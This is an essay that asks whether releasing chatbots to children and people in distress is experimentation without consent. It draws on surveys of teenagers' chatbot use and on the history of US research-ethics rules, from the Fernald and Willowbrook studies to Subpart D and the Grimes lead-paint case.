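# When Releasing AI Models to Children and Other Vulnerable People Becomes Experimentation Without Consent

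## The question, the people and the products

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are computer programs that can converse on almost any subject. Their developers release them to hundreds of millions of people, including children and people in mental distress, then watch what happens and revise the product. Some critics call this an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Mitch Prinstein (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September that young people "must not be the targets of a sweeping experiment in chatbot deployment."

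Prinstein is chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association. In the same testimony, Prinstein says AI could sharpen diagnosis and widen access to treatment. Prinstein never says what turns a deployment into an experiment, but the surrounding sentences give two hints. The first is that technology is moving much faster than research on it, so nobody yet knows what years of talking to chatbots do to a child. The second is that social media companies built platforms for data mining and harmed young people while no regulator stopped them. Someone could accept both points and still doubt that they amount to an experiment. Whether the charge is true depends on which of three meanings "experiment" has.

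### What "experiment" can mean

In the loosest sense, an experiment is any attempt whose outcome nobody knows in advance. Every release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, fits that description, because developers can test a model on thousands of sample conversations but cannot foresee everything it will produce for every user. In *Beyond algorithms*, an essay for the research office of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) raise the same problem when they ask on what terms companies should release bots they cannot control. But this sense is too broad as a reading of the Senate testimony, because it also covers opening a new playground, which children use without consent forms.

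Unlike most playground builders, many AI companies practise iterative deployment, in which they release successive versions of a model to the public and use what happens to improve the next one. The public's use becomes part of how the product is made. That brings a release closer to an experiment, although it still lacks the comparison a scientist would look for.

A controlled comparison gives different people different treatments, keeps everything else the same and measures the difference in results. Online, this is usually an A/B test, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of a product and measures their behaviour. Suppose a company gives half its teenage users a chatbot that suggests a break every hour, gives the other half one that doesn't, and measures how long each group keeps chatting. That is an experiment in the scientific sense, even if it does no harm and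 nobody outside the company sees the results. Launching a product to everyone at once is not an experiment in this sense, because there is no second group to compare.

The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with people, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A living person becomes a human subject when an investigator gets information from them through intervention or interaction, or uses private information that identifies them. Whether an activity is research depends on its purpose and design rather than its danger, so a harmless questionnaire can be research and a hazardous product launch may not be. The policy governs only research with federal support, so a study that a company funds itself can fall outside it even when the study meets the definition.

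Sometimes all these senses apply at once. Vosloo and Aptel describe an unauthorised study in which researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI bots on a Reddit debate forum for months. The bots passed as human users and tailored their arguments to each person's apparent age, gender and politics, and the researchers found them three to six times as persuasive as people. Nobody knew the outcome beforehand, the researchers made a comparison, and they wanted a general finding about persuasion. Suppose a company had instead run the same bots to learn which style of argument keeps customers talking, and had kept the results to itself. The people on the forum would have been in the same position, but the company could plausibly argue that the regulatory definition didn't cover its work, because it was improving a product and adding nothing to general knowledge.

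*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,458 American teenagers about chatbots. An outside review board approved the survey, which was run by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, but no federal rule requires such a board to approve the chatbots. The rules follow the purpose of an activity, and Pew's purpose was to produce knowledge for the public. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that the rules are backwards, even though answering a questionnaire is surely less risky than using a chatbot.

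Companies sometimes cross the line between commercial activity and research. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a version for 13- to 17-year-olds, OpenAI promises to "measure and publish what we are learning." That would be research on people if the company studied how thousands of teenagers behave when they use the model, but not if it only tested the model on written prompts.

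### Review, consent and assent

When an activity counts as research on people, a review board must approve it before it starts. American rules call this committee an institutional review board, or IRB. Researchers must also obtain informed consent, which is a competent person's voluntary agreement to take part after hearing the purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives. A child cannot legally give informed consent, so researchers need parental permission, which is the agreement of a parent or guardian. They generally also seek the child's assent, meaning the child must actively agree and not merely fail to object. US rules on research with children, known as Subpart D, also limit what a board may approve based on the risk and the expected benefit.

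Critics of chatbot releases often say that consent is missing, but they do not all mean the same kind of consent. Prinstein argues that most adolescents cannot meaningfully consent to AI companies' data collection, because they cannot grasp how a company might store and analyse each intimate disclosure. Vosloo and Aptel go beyond privacy, arguing that most children in digital systems built for engagement and profit never gave informed consent and may not understand the risks. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that anyone owed these children informed consent in the research sense, which doctors and researchers must obtain but sellers of ordinary products such as bicycles need not. To conclude that a release was wrong because the children never consented, a critic has to show that releasing a chatbot is more like running a study or giving a treatment than like selling a bicycle.

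### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable person is someone less able than most to protect their own interests, because of age, illness, dependence or circumstances. One way to apply this definition is to list vulnerable groups, as US research rules do when they add protections for children and prisoners. A list is useful because anyone can check whether a person belongs to a group on it, such as people under 18.

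The drawback is that the facts used to justify the list usually apply to people outside it too. Prinstein puts adolescence at roughly ages 10 to 25. On his account, the brain regions behind the craving for attention and approval mature quickly at the start of puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses and weighs risks, does not fully mature until the mid-20s. If that gap makes a 16-year-old vulnerable to a flattering chatbot, a 19-year-old is not much safer.

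The other account treats vulnerability as a situation that anyone can fall into. A healthy adult becomes vulnerable in a suicidal crisis, in a first episode of psychosis or in the weeks after a loved one's death. A family that lives on aid becomes vulnerable when the agency moves its services to a chatbot and the family feels unable to refuse. Vulnerability may last one night or many years, and it often depends more on a person's circumstances than on their personal traits.

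Survey evidence fits this second account fairly well. The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, and Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely as others to have used generative AI for their mental health. Of those who had used it that way, 65% said they had no one they trusted to confide in. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that such use is also markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people in England. These correlations do not show that the chatbots did any harm, but they bear on consent, because someone with no other source of help is poorly placed to refuse.

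The two accounts of vulnerability imply different duties for a company. A company can ask for a date of birth when someone signs up, but it can't find out then whether that person will later lose a parent. Because the same person may use a general-purpose chatbot before, during and after a crisis, a safeguard that works only at sign-up will miss most people whose vulnerability comes from their situation.

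### How many children use chatbots, and for what

In Britain, children are now more likely than adults to use chatbots. The newest figures come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published by Ofcom, the communications regulator, on 24 November. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, and that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so every day.

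*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a national US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, found that 36% of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. Nearly half of teenagers, and about a quarter of those aged 9 to 12, use one at least weekly. An earlier Common Sense Media survey, published in June 2026, found that 86% use AI of any kind, while the later survey, from October, found that 65% had used chatbots in their free time.

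Some parents don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, 64% of teenagers said they used them, but only about half of parents said their teenager did. More than four in ten of the children in the June survey said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

Teenagers mostly use chatbots for ordinary things. McClain and colleagues found that 57% had used them to look for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 11% of teenage users told Common Sense Media that they enjoyed AI "a lot", which suggests that many treat it as a tool, like a search engine. This does not fit well with the idea of a generation hooked on flattery. But we learn little from these figures about the minority who turn to chatbots when they are lonely or desperate.

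Published estimates of the share of young people who use chatbots for emotional support or company range from about 3% to nearly two-thirds. Sandle reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Telecompaper reports that 9% of British users aged 8 to 17 used them for company or someone to talk to, and McClain and colleagues found that 12% of American teenagers had sought emotional support or advice. In the national sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 described in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% used chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students in which nearly two-thirds used chatbots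 both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of distress.

Much of this spread comes from how the questions were worded. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR about repeatedly asking ChatGPT, before a chemistry test, whether everything would be OK. That would count as a moment of stress under the broadest wording but hardly as mental health support under the narrowest. The sample matters too, because the 5,500 students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the Jed Foundation (2026) and so do not represent the whole country. The RAND figures are the most useful for seeing a trend, since RAND's survey a year earlier had found 13.1%. RAND also found that 63% of those who had sought such advice had told nobody. Even the low estimate of 3% would be more than 100,000 adolescents in England.

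### How the models reach them

The simplest way for a child to use a chatbot is through an ordinary account. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion. Common Sense Media concludes that age limits do not appear to be working. Some of that use may be within the rules, because Google announced in 2025 that it would open Gemini to under-13s with a parent's permission. Some chatbots have teen versions for older children. OpenAI now places users in its teen version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

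Other children never sign up for a chatbot. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, apps that children already had on their phones. Vosloo and Aptel see this as the way chatbots spread worldwide. In 2023 the most popular generative AI tool among British children was a chatbot inside Snapchat.

Companion apps offer a character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant and may message the user first. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported on use among American teenagers in 2025. Its figure is much higher than the 16% of teenagers in the Pew survey who had used chatbots for casual conversation, probably because the two surveys counted different things.

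Children also encounter AI through school. Many turn to a chatbot for help with homework, and teachers may bring AI into the classroom. OpenAI offers educators and school districts their own product, ChatGPT for Teachers. The youngest children meet AI in toys. Prinstein told the Senate that toymakers and technology companies were building companions for children from birth to age 6, who are unlikely to realise that the voice in the teddy bear is not a person. He also testified that almost half of young children rely on AI daily, but that figure is for voice assistants, an older and much more limited technology than chatbots.

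### Three views and what divides them

There are roughly three views of these releases. Some people hold that any release with uncertain effects is an experiment on its users, and that the company owes them what a researcher owes a subject. Others hold that a release is ordinary commerce, which consumer law and the courts already govern, and that research rules should not apply. Still others think protection should increase with the risk, whether or not the release is called an experiment.

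They differ on three questions of fact and judgement. What do companies test on their users, and what do they learn from it? Has any user, parent or child given valid consent to this? How large is the risk to a child or a person in crisis, compared with the risks of daily life?

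## How research on children came to be regulated

American doctors, officials and philosophers were arguing about consent and risk in research on children long before chatbots existed. They developed rules in response to particular studies. In some of these studies, researchers wronged the children despite signed consent forms, official approval or harmless doses.

### The Nuremberg Code and the Fernald science club

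In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judges also set out ten principles for experiments on people. Under the first principle of *The Nuremberg Code*, the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and the subject must have the legal capacity to give it. Children lack that capacity, so the code, read literally, bars every experiment on them, including trials of vaccines for childhood diseases.

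The judges may not have intended this. In *Research Involving Children* (1977), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974, quoted two doctors who had advised the Nuremberg prosecution. Leo Alexander recalled that an early draft let next of kin consent for incompetent patients, and thought the judges probably dropped the provision because their cases didn't involve such patients. Andrew Ivy assumed that guardians would consent for the mentally ill, whom the law likened to children. The judges left no explanation. The World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki allowed guardians to consent, and American medical societies accepted that version.

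Meanwhile, American researchers were experimenting on children with very little consent of any kind. From 1946 to 1953, scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fed breakfast cereal containing traces of radioactive iron or calcium to boys at the Fernald School, a Massachusetts institution for children whom the state labelled mentally retarded. The scientists wanted to know how well the body absorbs minerals from cereal. ACHRE, the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, found that the National Institutes of Health, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Quaker Oats Company paid for the study.

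The school's superintendent, Malcolm Farrell, wrote to parents on 2 November 1949 about a special diet for "our brighter patients", rich in cereals, iron and vitamins, with some blood tests. He wrote that the tests would cause "no discomfort or change in their physical condition other than possibly improvement", and did not mention radioactivity. The Harvard Crimson reprinted the letter in *The Human Cost*. According to the Crimson's *Cold War Radiation Tests on Children*, Clemens Benda, another doctor at the school, told parents in a 1953 letter that he would take silence as permission.

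The boys belonged to a "science club", whose members went to ball games and to parties at MIT. "It was something for us to do," one of them, Charles Dyer, recalled in 1994, when a state task force published its findings. MIT News reported in *Task force finds fernald research had no significant health effects* that the 74 boys had received between 30% and 99% less radiation than the stricter limits of 1994 allowed. The task force still concluded that the researchers had violated the boys' human rights. The researchers had not told families that the studies offered no treatment, and the outings had unfairly enticed boys who had little else. The superintendent could also approve a study and then consent to it on behalf of children in the state's care.

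So the Fernald studies are a fairly clear case of research that was wrong without being dangerous. They also show how hard it can be to check for harm afterwards. Staff had entered nothing about the research in the boys' medical records, and the task force could identify the boys only because MIT graduate students had kept records for their dissertations. ACHRE found 37 radiation studies from 1944 to 1974 that offered the children in them no medical benefit. It looked closely at the 21 that the federal government had run or funded, but for most of them it could find little information about who had given permission.

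### A mass trial that parents signed up for

On 26 April 1954, less than a year after the last Fernald cereal studies, a charity called the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis began testing Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. About 1.8 million American schoolchildren took part. In some areas, roughly 400,000 children received either the vaccine or an inactive injection at random, and neither families nor doctors knew which. In other areas, nurses vaccinated second-graders, and the organisers compared them with first- and third-graders.

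Parents knew that the vaccine was unproven, and they signed a form *requesting* that their child take part. The wording was partly salesmanship, but parents also knew the disease, which had paralysed children in their own towns, and many had given money to the charity looking for a cure. An outside scientist, Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, evaluated the results and announced them on 12 April 1955. In the areas with random assignment, 28 of every 100,000 vaccinated children had caught polio, compared with 71 of every 100,000 who received the inactive injection.

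This experiment involved more than 20,000 times as many children as the one at Fernald, and the organisers still asked parents first. It showed that the vaccine worked, but that did not make the vaccine's release safe, because the trial could not test whether every factory would make it properly. The government licensed the vaccine on the day of the announcement, and within weeks a manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had shipped batches that contained live virus. They paralysed about 200 people and killed 10.

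### Willowbrook

New York State designed the Willowbrook State School on Staten Island for 3,000 intellectually disabled children. It held 4,000 residents in 1955 and eventually more than 6,000. Hepatitis, an infection of the liver, spread constantly among them. In 1956 Saul Krugman, a paediatrician at New York University, and colleagues began deliberately infecting newly admitted children with the virus. They wanted to follow the course of the disease and learn whether gamma globulin, antibodies prepared from human blood, could protect against it. More than 700 children took part in the studies, though the researchers did not infect all of them, according to the Education Development Center's *Willowbrook Hepatitis Experiments* (2009).

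In *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited*, Krugman (1986) still considered the work ethical, for five reasons. Most newly admitted children would have caught hepatitis anyway. Blood tests in the 1970s found signs of past infection in more than 90% of residents. The disease was mild at ages 3 to 10. An infection would leave the child immune. The children lived in a clean, well-staffed unit, away from the dysentery and chest infections in the rest of the school. The researchers took only children whose parents had agreed, and no wards of the state. Krugman added that four bodies had approved the plan in 1956, including two state departments and a board that advised the armed forces on epidemics.

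Krugman et al. (1967), in *Infectious Hepatitis*, reported that parents gave written consent after learning the details and potential risks. But in a November 1958 letter, reproduced by the Education Development Center, the researchers named no risks. "Virus is introduced and gamma globulin given later to some," they wrote, so that the child would have a mild attack or none. They then offered parents "this new form of prevention", which a parent could easily have taken for a vaccine. Later the team invited parents to the school in groups, showed them round, answered questions and gave them about two weeks to decide, which was a real improvement.

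It didn't help with the pressure on families, though. Dubois (2024) notes in *Hepatitis Studies at the Willowbrook State School for Children with Mental Retardation* that the experimental wing sometimes had the only places available. A parent who could not cope at home and faced a long waiting list could sign the form or go without a place.

In a 1971 letter to the medical journal the *Lancet*, included in Goldby, Krugman and colleagues' *The Willowbrook Letters*, the physician Stephen Goldby wrote that nobody may experiment on a child who cannot benefit, even if the parents consent. Joan Giles, who worked with Krugman, replied that a farmer may pull up seedlings to destroy them or to replant them in better soil, and that nobody can judge the act without knowing the motive.

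Few people thought that Giles and Krugman wished the children harm, so Krugman's factual claims seem to matter more than motive. Two of them, that infection was inevitable and that the disease was mild, are weaker than they look. The Education Development Center cites later estimates that put a child's risk of catching hepatitis at Willowbrook at 30% to 50%, which is far from inevitable. Until 1967 the researchers also believed that they were dealing with one kind of hepatitis, but there were two, and the second, hepatitis B, can cause cirrhosis and liver cancer decades later. Bunk's *The Horrors of Hepatitis Research*, a review of the historian Sydney Halpern's book on these experiments, reports that the infection becomes chronic in about 30% of people who catch it before the age of 19. Krugman reported that hepatitis B, too, was generally mild at Willowbrook, but a mild first illness is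 little guide to whether a child will develop liver disease later in life.

Even if the children would have caught hepatitis anyway, Krugman's defense relied on a questionable comparison between an infected child in a clean ward and a neglected child in a filthy one. The researchers could have offered the clean ward and the gamma globulin without the virus, as they did for their comparison group. Anyone who defends exposing children to something because they would meet it regardless has to explain why the right comparison is with what would have happened to them otherwise, rather than with what those responsible could have offered.

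### Thalidomide and the investigational label

Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could send an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigational use" without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was unapproved. Richardson-Merrell used this rule to promote thalidomide, a sedative it expected to sell. It sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to roughly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. Its sales staff told doctors they did not have to report their results.

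Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. In November 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. About 10,000 such children were born worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. When the agency tried to recover the tablets, it found that many doctors had kept no record of who had taken them.

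Congress amended the law in October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to give the FDA their plans before testing it on people. Doctors had to get consent from the people they tested it on, with a large exception for cases where they judged that doing so was unfeasible or contrary to the patient's interests.

Richardson-Merrell called its sales campaign research because research was then less regulated than sales. The complaint against chatbot companies is that they conduct research and call it a product. In both cases the company gains from using the label that brings fewer duties, which is a reason to look at what the company actually does to people.

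### Ramsey against McCormick

By 1970 nobody had settled whether a parent could volunteer a child for research that would not help the child. Two American theologians took opposite sides, and the National Commission later examined both arguments in detail.

In *The Patient as Person* (1970), Paul Ramsey argued that researchers may not use anyone in research that doesn't benefit them without their informed consent. A young child cannot give that consent, and a parent cannot give it for them, because parents hold their authority in trust for the child's own care and may not use it for the good of others. Ramsey concluded that researchers may include a young child only when the research might help that child. He applied this even to harmless studies, which he thought would still treat the child as an object. He accepted that some of the research this ruled out might be morally important, but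 held that in such a dilemma one should "sin bravely" on the side of avoiding harm.

From 1974 onwards, Richard McCormick argued that we all have a duty to help other people when the burden on us is small, simply because we belong to the human community. Children belong to it too, so they share this duty. If a child ought to agree to a study, McCormick reasoned, we may presume that the child would agree, and the parent's consent merely expresses that presumed agreement. McCormick applied this argument only to studies with no more than minimal risk.

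The Commission objected that Ramsey's argument would forbid too much, including watching children in a playground or giving them a pencil-and-paper puzzle. The argument also assumes that any child in a study that doesn't benefit them is treated as a *mere* means, but a researcher who must keep risks low and stop if the child objects is not free to use the child however they like.

Ramsey spotted a worse problem with McCormick's position. We ask for consent so that people can refuse things that others think they ought to do. If a duty to take part were enough to presume consent, researchers could enrol unwilling adults on the same ground. And if the duty is what justifies the study, the parent's permission is unnecessary. McCormick was willing to accept the conscription of adults, but few others were.

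William Bartholome, a paediatrician, proposed a middle position. He argued that from about the age of five to seven, children can learn generosity by choosing to help in a study, so taking part does benefit them. This argument gives the child's own willingness a proper role, but it gives no reason for including babies, whom medicine also needs to study.

Ramsey argued that nobody can presume a small child's consent, and that this settles whether research on children is permissible. Only the first claim seems right. The Commission reached much the same view.

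### The National Commission and the Belmont principles

Congress created the Commission through the National Research Act of 1974. The scandals that led to the Act included Willowbrook and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left syphilis untreated in hundreds of Black men for decades. The Commission delivered its report on children in September 1977.

The Commission's main change was to call a parent's agreement "permission" rather than "consent", and to treat it as an ordinary part of bringing up a child. The Commission thought that most children could assent from the age of seven, and that a younger child's objection should usually count as well. To explain why parents may permit a little risk with no benefit, it pointed out that they already let children ski and play contact sports.

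The members disagreed about studies that carry a "minor" increase over minimal risk and do not benefit the child. Most accepted such studies under strict conditions because they could help other children with the same illness. Two members, Robert Cooke and Robert Turtle, dissented. Cooke objected that parents were volunteering their children, and that the word "minor" let each review board set its own limit. A third member, David Louisell, voted in favour but thought that only an essential social need, comparable to the need for a military draft, could justify exposing children to more than minimal risk for others' benefit.

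In April 1979 the Commission set out three general principles in *The Belmont Report*, which also tries to draw a boundary between research and medical practice. Respect for persons means accepting the choices of people who can choose for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means seeking benefits and keeping harm low. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not pick the children in an institution because they are easy to reach. In its earlier work on children, the Commission had also used these principles to set an order of testing: animals and adults first where possible, then older children, then infants.

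### Subpart D, section by section

On 8 March 1983, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turned most of these recommendations into rules for the research on children that it conducts or funds. *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) divides this research into four tiers.

| Section | Risk to the child | Direct benefit to the child | Who approves | Parental permission |
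| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 404 | No more than minimal | Not needed | Review board | One parent may be enough |
| 405 | More than minimal | Must be in prospect | Review board | One parent may be enough |
| 406 | A minor increase over minimal | None | Review board | Both parents, with exceptions |
| 407 | Whatever does not fit the other tiers | Not needed | Secretary of HHS | Both parents, with exceptions |

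Suppose researchers want to study children with asthma. A short questionnaire about symptoms would normally fall under section 404, and the board would mainly check that the researchers had arranged for permission and assent.

A trial of a new inhaler with possible side effects would fall under section 405. The board must find that the expected benefit to these children justifies the risk, and that the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good for them as that of the available alternatives. The second condition is harder to meet, because if an existing inhaler already works well and safely, the researchers can't justify a riskier one by showing that it is better than no treatment. Willowbrook would probably have failed the second condition, since the researchers could have given the children gamma globulin without the virus.

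If the researchers add a chest scan for their data that the children do not need for their care, the inhaler's benefits cannot justify the scan's risks. The board must judge the scan separately, under section 406. The scan's risk can be no more than slightly above minimal, and the scan must resemble what these children go through anyway. It must also yield knowledge that is vitally important for understanding or treating their own disorder or condition. On the usual reading, healthy children have no disorder or condition to study, so a board cannot approve extra risk for them under this section.

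Section 407 covers studies that a board cannot approve but that might help with a serious problem in children's health or welfare. The Commission had in mind something like a vaccine against a threatened epidemic. The Secretary must consult a panel of experts and let the public comment before deciding whether to allow a study. According to HHS guidance, the department convenes this panel only for research that it conducts or supports. For research funded from outside government, it only recommends that the institution consider assembling its own independent experts and asking the local community for its views.

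Section 408 sets out who must agree. In the two tiers where both parents must give permission, one parent's permission is enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child. A board may waive parental permission when it would not protect the child, as with a study of neglected or abused children, but it must substitute another protection. Teenagers who can legally agree to a treatment on their own, as many can for sexually transmitted infections, do not count as children in a study of that treatment.

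The regulation lets boards decide which children can assent, based on their age, maturity and psychological state, rather than adopting the Commission's age of seven. Where a board requires assent, a child's refusal stands even if both parents have said yes, according to HHS's answers to common questions. The board may waive assent when the children are too young or ill to consult, when the study offers an important health benefit that they cannot get elsewhere, or when the rules would let it waive an adult's consent. Children in state care who take part in research under section 406 or 407 must also have an independent advocate. This addresses the problem at Fernald, where the man who approved the research also gave consent for the wards.

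Federal rules for funded research have no equivalent of Subpart D for adults who cannot make decisions for themselves, although other subparts protect pregnant women and prisoners. In 1978 the government proposed rules for people in mental institutions, but it never adopted them. Review boards must add safeguards for adults with impaired decision-making capacity, and someone with legal authority may consent for them, but the rules do not set tiers that limit the risk, as Subpart D does for children.

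### Grimes and the lead-paint houses

In all these studies, researchers or doctors gave children a substance. But in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), families were just living in rented homes, which makes the case the closest precedent for studying children exposed to an ordinary product.

Lead in old paint damages young children's brains, and in the early 1990s much of Baltimore's cheap housing contained a lot of it. Removing it all could cost more than a landlord was willing to spend. In 1993 researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's hospital and research centre affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, used federal money to begin testing cheaper repairs. They tested three levels of partial repair, costing from about $1,650 to $7,000, in about 25 homes each. They compared these homes with others that had already been fully treated and with newer homes that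 had never contained lead paint. Healthy young children lived in the homes, and the researchers measured the lead in the dust and in the children's blood.

The parents signed consent forms explaining that the repairs would not remove all the lead. The forms did not make clear that the researchers would judge the repairs partly by how much lead built up in the children. In 1993 the lead level in the blood of one girl, Ericka Grimes, rose from 9 to 32 micrograms per decilitre. Federal health officials at the time were already concerned at 10. Her mother complained that the institute had taken about nine months to tell her it had found high lead levels in the home's dust.

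A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the researchers owed the family no legal duty. Maryland's highest court reversed that decision in August 2001. It held that a research agreement can create a contract and a special relationship, and with them a duty to warn people about dangers the researchers discover. It also ruled that a parent cannot consent to research that offers a child no treatment and carries "any risk" of injury. Two months later the court explained that "any risk" meant any risk beyond the minimal kind found in all activities. Even with that limit, the rule was close to Ramsey's position and stricter than section 406. The court did not decide whether the institute had harmed anyone, and its ruling is binding only in Maryland.

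The researchers had a good reply. Most poor families in Baltimore lived in homes with no repairs, so the children in the study were probably safer than their neighbours, and cheap repairs that worked would have protected thousands more. This is a much better version of Krugman's argument, because these researchers reduced a hazard rather than adding one. It answers the charge that the study made the children worse off, but it does not explain why a mother was not told sooner about the lead in her household dust.

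The institute had recruited the families and had their signatures, which gave the court a research agreement to enforce, whereas a chatbot company usually has only its terms of use. But a company that makes the product, sets its behaviour and collects the data has more control over the exposure than the Baltimore researchers, who had not made the paint. In 2002 Maryland passed a law that applies the federal research rules to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it.

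### The harm of leaving children out

Protecting children from research also left doctors with little evidence about how to treat them. After 1962 a company had to prove that a drug worked for the uses on its label, and it was easiest to test the drug on adults and print a warning that nobody had established its safety in children. Doctors prescribed such drugs to children anyway, because sick children needed treatment. In the 1960s the paediatrician Harry Shirkey called these children "therapeutic orphans". As late as the early 1990s, about four-fifths of American drug labels had no adequate instructions for children.

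Doctors usually guessed a dose from the child's weight, sometimes wrongly. Each untested prescription was a small experiment on one child, and usually nobody recorded the result. In the 1950s some newborns died after doctors gave them chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that their livers could not yet break down. In the same period, doctors routinely gave premature babies extra oxygen, until a controlled trial in 1953 and 1954 confirmed that too much of it was blinding them. By then about 10,000 had lost their sight. The National Commission cited oxygen as a reason for doing research on children, because without research a harmful routine can go on for years.

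In 1997 Congress passed a law that rewards companies for carrying out paediatric studies the FDA asks for. They get six more months without competition from cheaper copies of the drug, which can be worth far more than the studies cost. In 1998 the FDA also began requiring companies seeking approval for a new drug to assess it in children for the same uses, unless the agency waived or postponed this. A court suspended that rule in October 2002, and Congress wrote much of it into law the following year. In 2012 Congress made both the reward and the requirement permanent.

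More children entered drug trials as a result, and they needed protection too. In 2000 Congress ordered the FDA to extend Subpart D's protections to trials funded by companies. The agency began applying nearly identical safeguards in April 2001 and made them final in the Federal Register (2013).

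## The view that every uncertain release is an experiment on its users

A company must test a new drug on people under supervision before selling it, but it can sell most other new products without such tests, even if it knows just as little about what they will do. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a chapter in a university textbook, points out that we control medical experiments strictly because they expose people to unknown hazards with unknown probabilities, yet many new technologies do the same. Some philosophers and sociologists conclude that a company releasing such a technology is experimenting on its users, even if it doesn't call the release an experiment, and owes them something like what a researcher owes a subject.

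### Society as a laboratory

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger taught engineering students to see their work as social experimentation. Engineers can't predict everything a design will do once people depend on it, so the public finds out by living with it. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers need the public's informed consent.

Two German sociologists, Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer, developed a similar idea from the study of accidents and pollution, and published it in German in the late 1980s as *Gesellschaft als Labor*. The English version, *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994), starts from a privilege that scientists have. Since the 17th century, societies have let scientists make mistakes without holding them responsible for the consequences, and knowledge has grown faster as a result. But scientists have this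 privilege only because their failures stay inside the laboratory, where they can stop or reverse an experiment. When they move the test outside, other people bear the consequences of their mistakes.

Krohn and Weyer's most disturbing example is dioxin, a poisonous by-product in weedkillers sold from about 1950. Workers who made the weedkillers developed a severe skin disease. In 1957 the German manufacturer Boehringer wrote to manufacturers around the world about the danger and a safer production method. Dow, an American company, filed the letter and forgot it. Opponents in court later said Dow had done no research on long-term exposure. Krohn and Weyer answer that "the exposure was the research process", because scientists learned what dioxin does by examining the people and places it had reached. After 1957, though, a good deal of the harm looks like ordinary negligence, which we can condemn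 without any theory of experiments.

In 2007 the Expert Group on Science and Governance, which advised the European Commission, took up the idea in *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously*. The group argued that however carefully a company tests an innovation, people will use it in conditions that the tests didn't cover. Citizens may therefore find themselves in experiments "which are not called by name". The group asked who helps to design these experiments, who interprets the results and who can veto them. It offered no simple solution, but thought governments should at least admit the problem.

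The group's main example is a failed prediction about sheep after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Radioactive caesium fell on the hills of England's Lake District, and government scientists announced that sheep there would be safe to eat. They had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does. But the hill soil was peaty, and the grass and lambs stayed radioactive. The scientists hadn't tested their assumption because they hadn't noticed making it. More testing wouldn't necessarily have helped, but reading earlier research would have, because British researchers had published the relevant facts about peaty soils in the 1960s.

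### Van de Poel's argument

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel gives the most careful version of this view in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Laboratory tests and forecasts reduce the uncertainty, but surprises remain likely. Forecasters may also be distracted by exciting but improbable scenarios, such as tiny self-replicating robots consuming the planet. People therefore often discover the important effects only after release. For this reason, he argues that introducing such a technology is a de facto social experiment, even if nobody planned one.

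Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what it will do to society, but by the time its effects are clear, society has come to depend on it. Most policies try to escape this dilemma through better prediction. Since some experimenting is unavoidable, Van de Poel wants people to do it deliberately, by introducing the technology gradually, watching closely and keeping the ability to change course. He doesn't conclude that companies should stop releasing new things.

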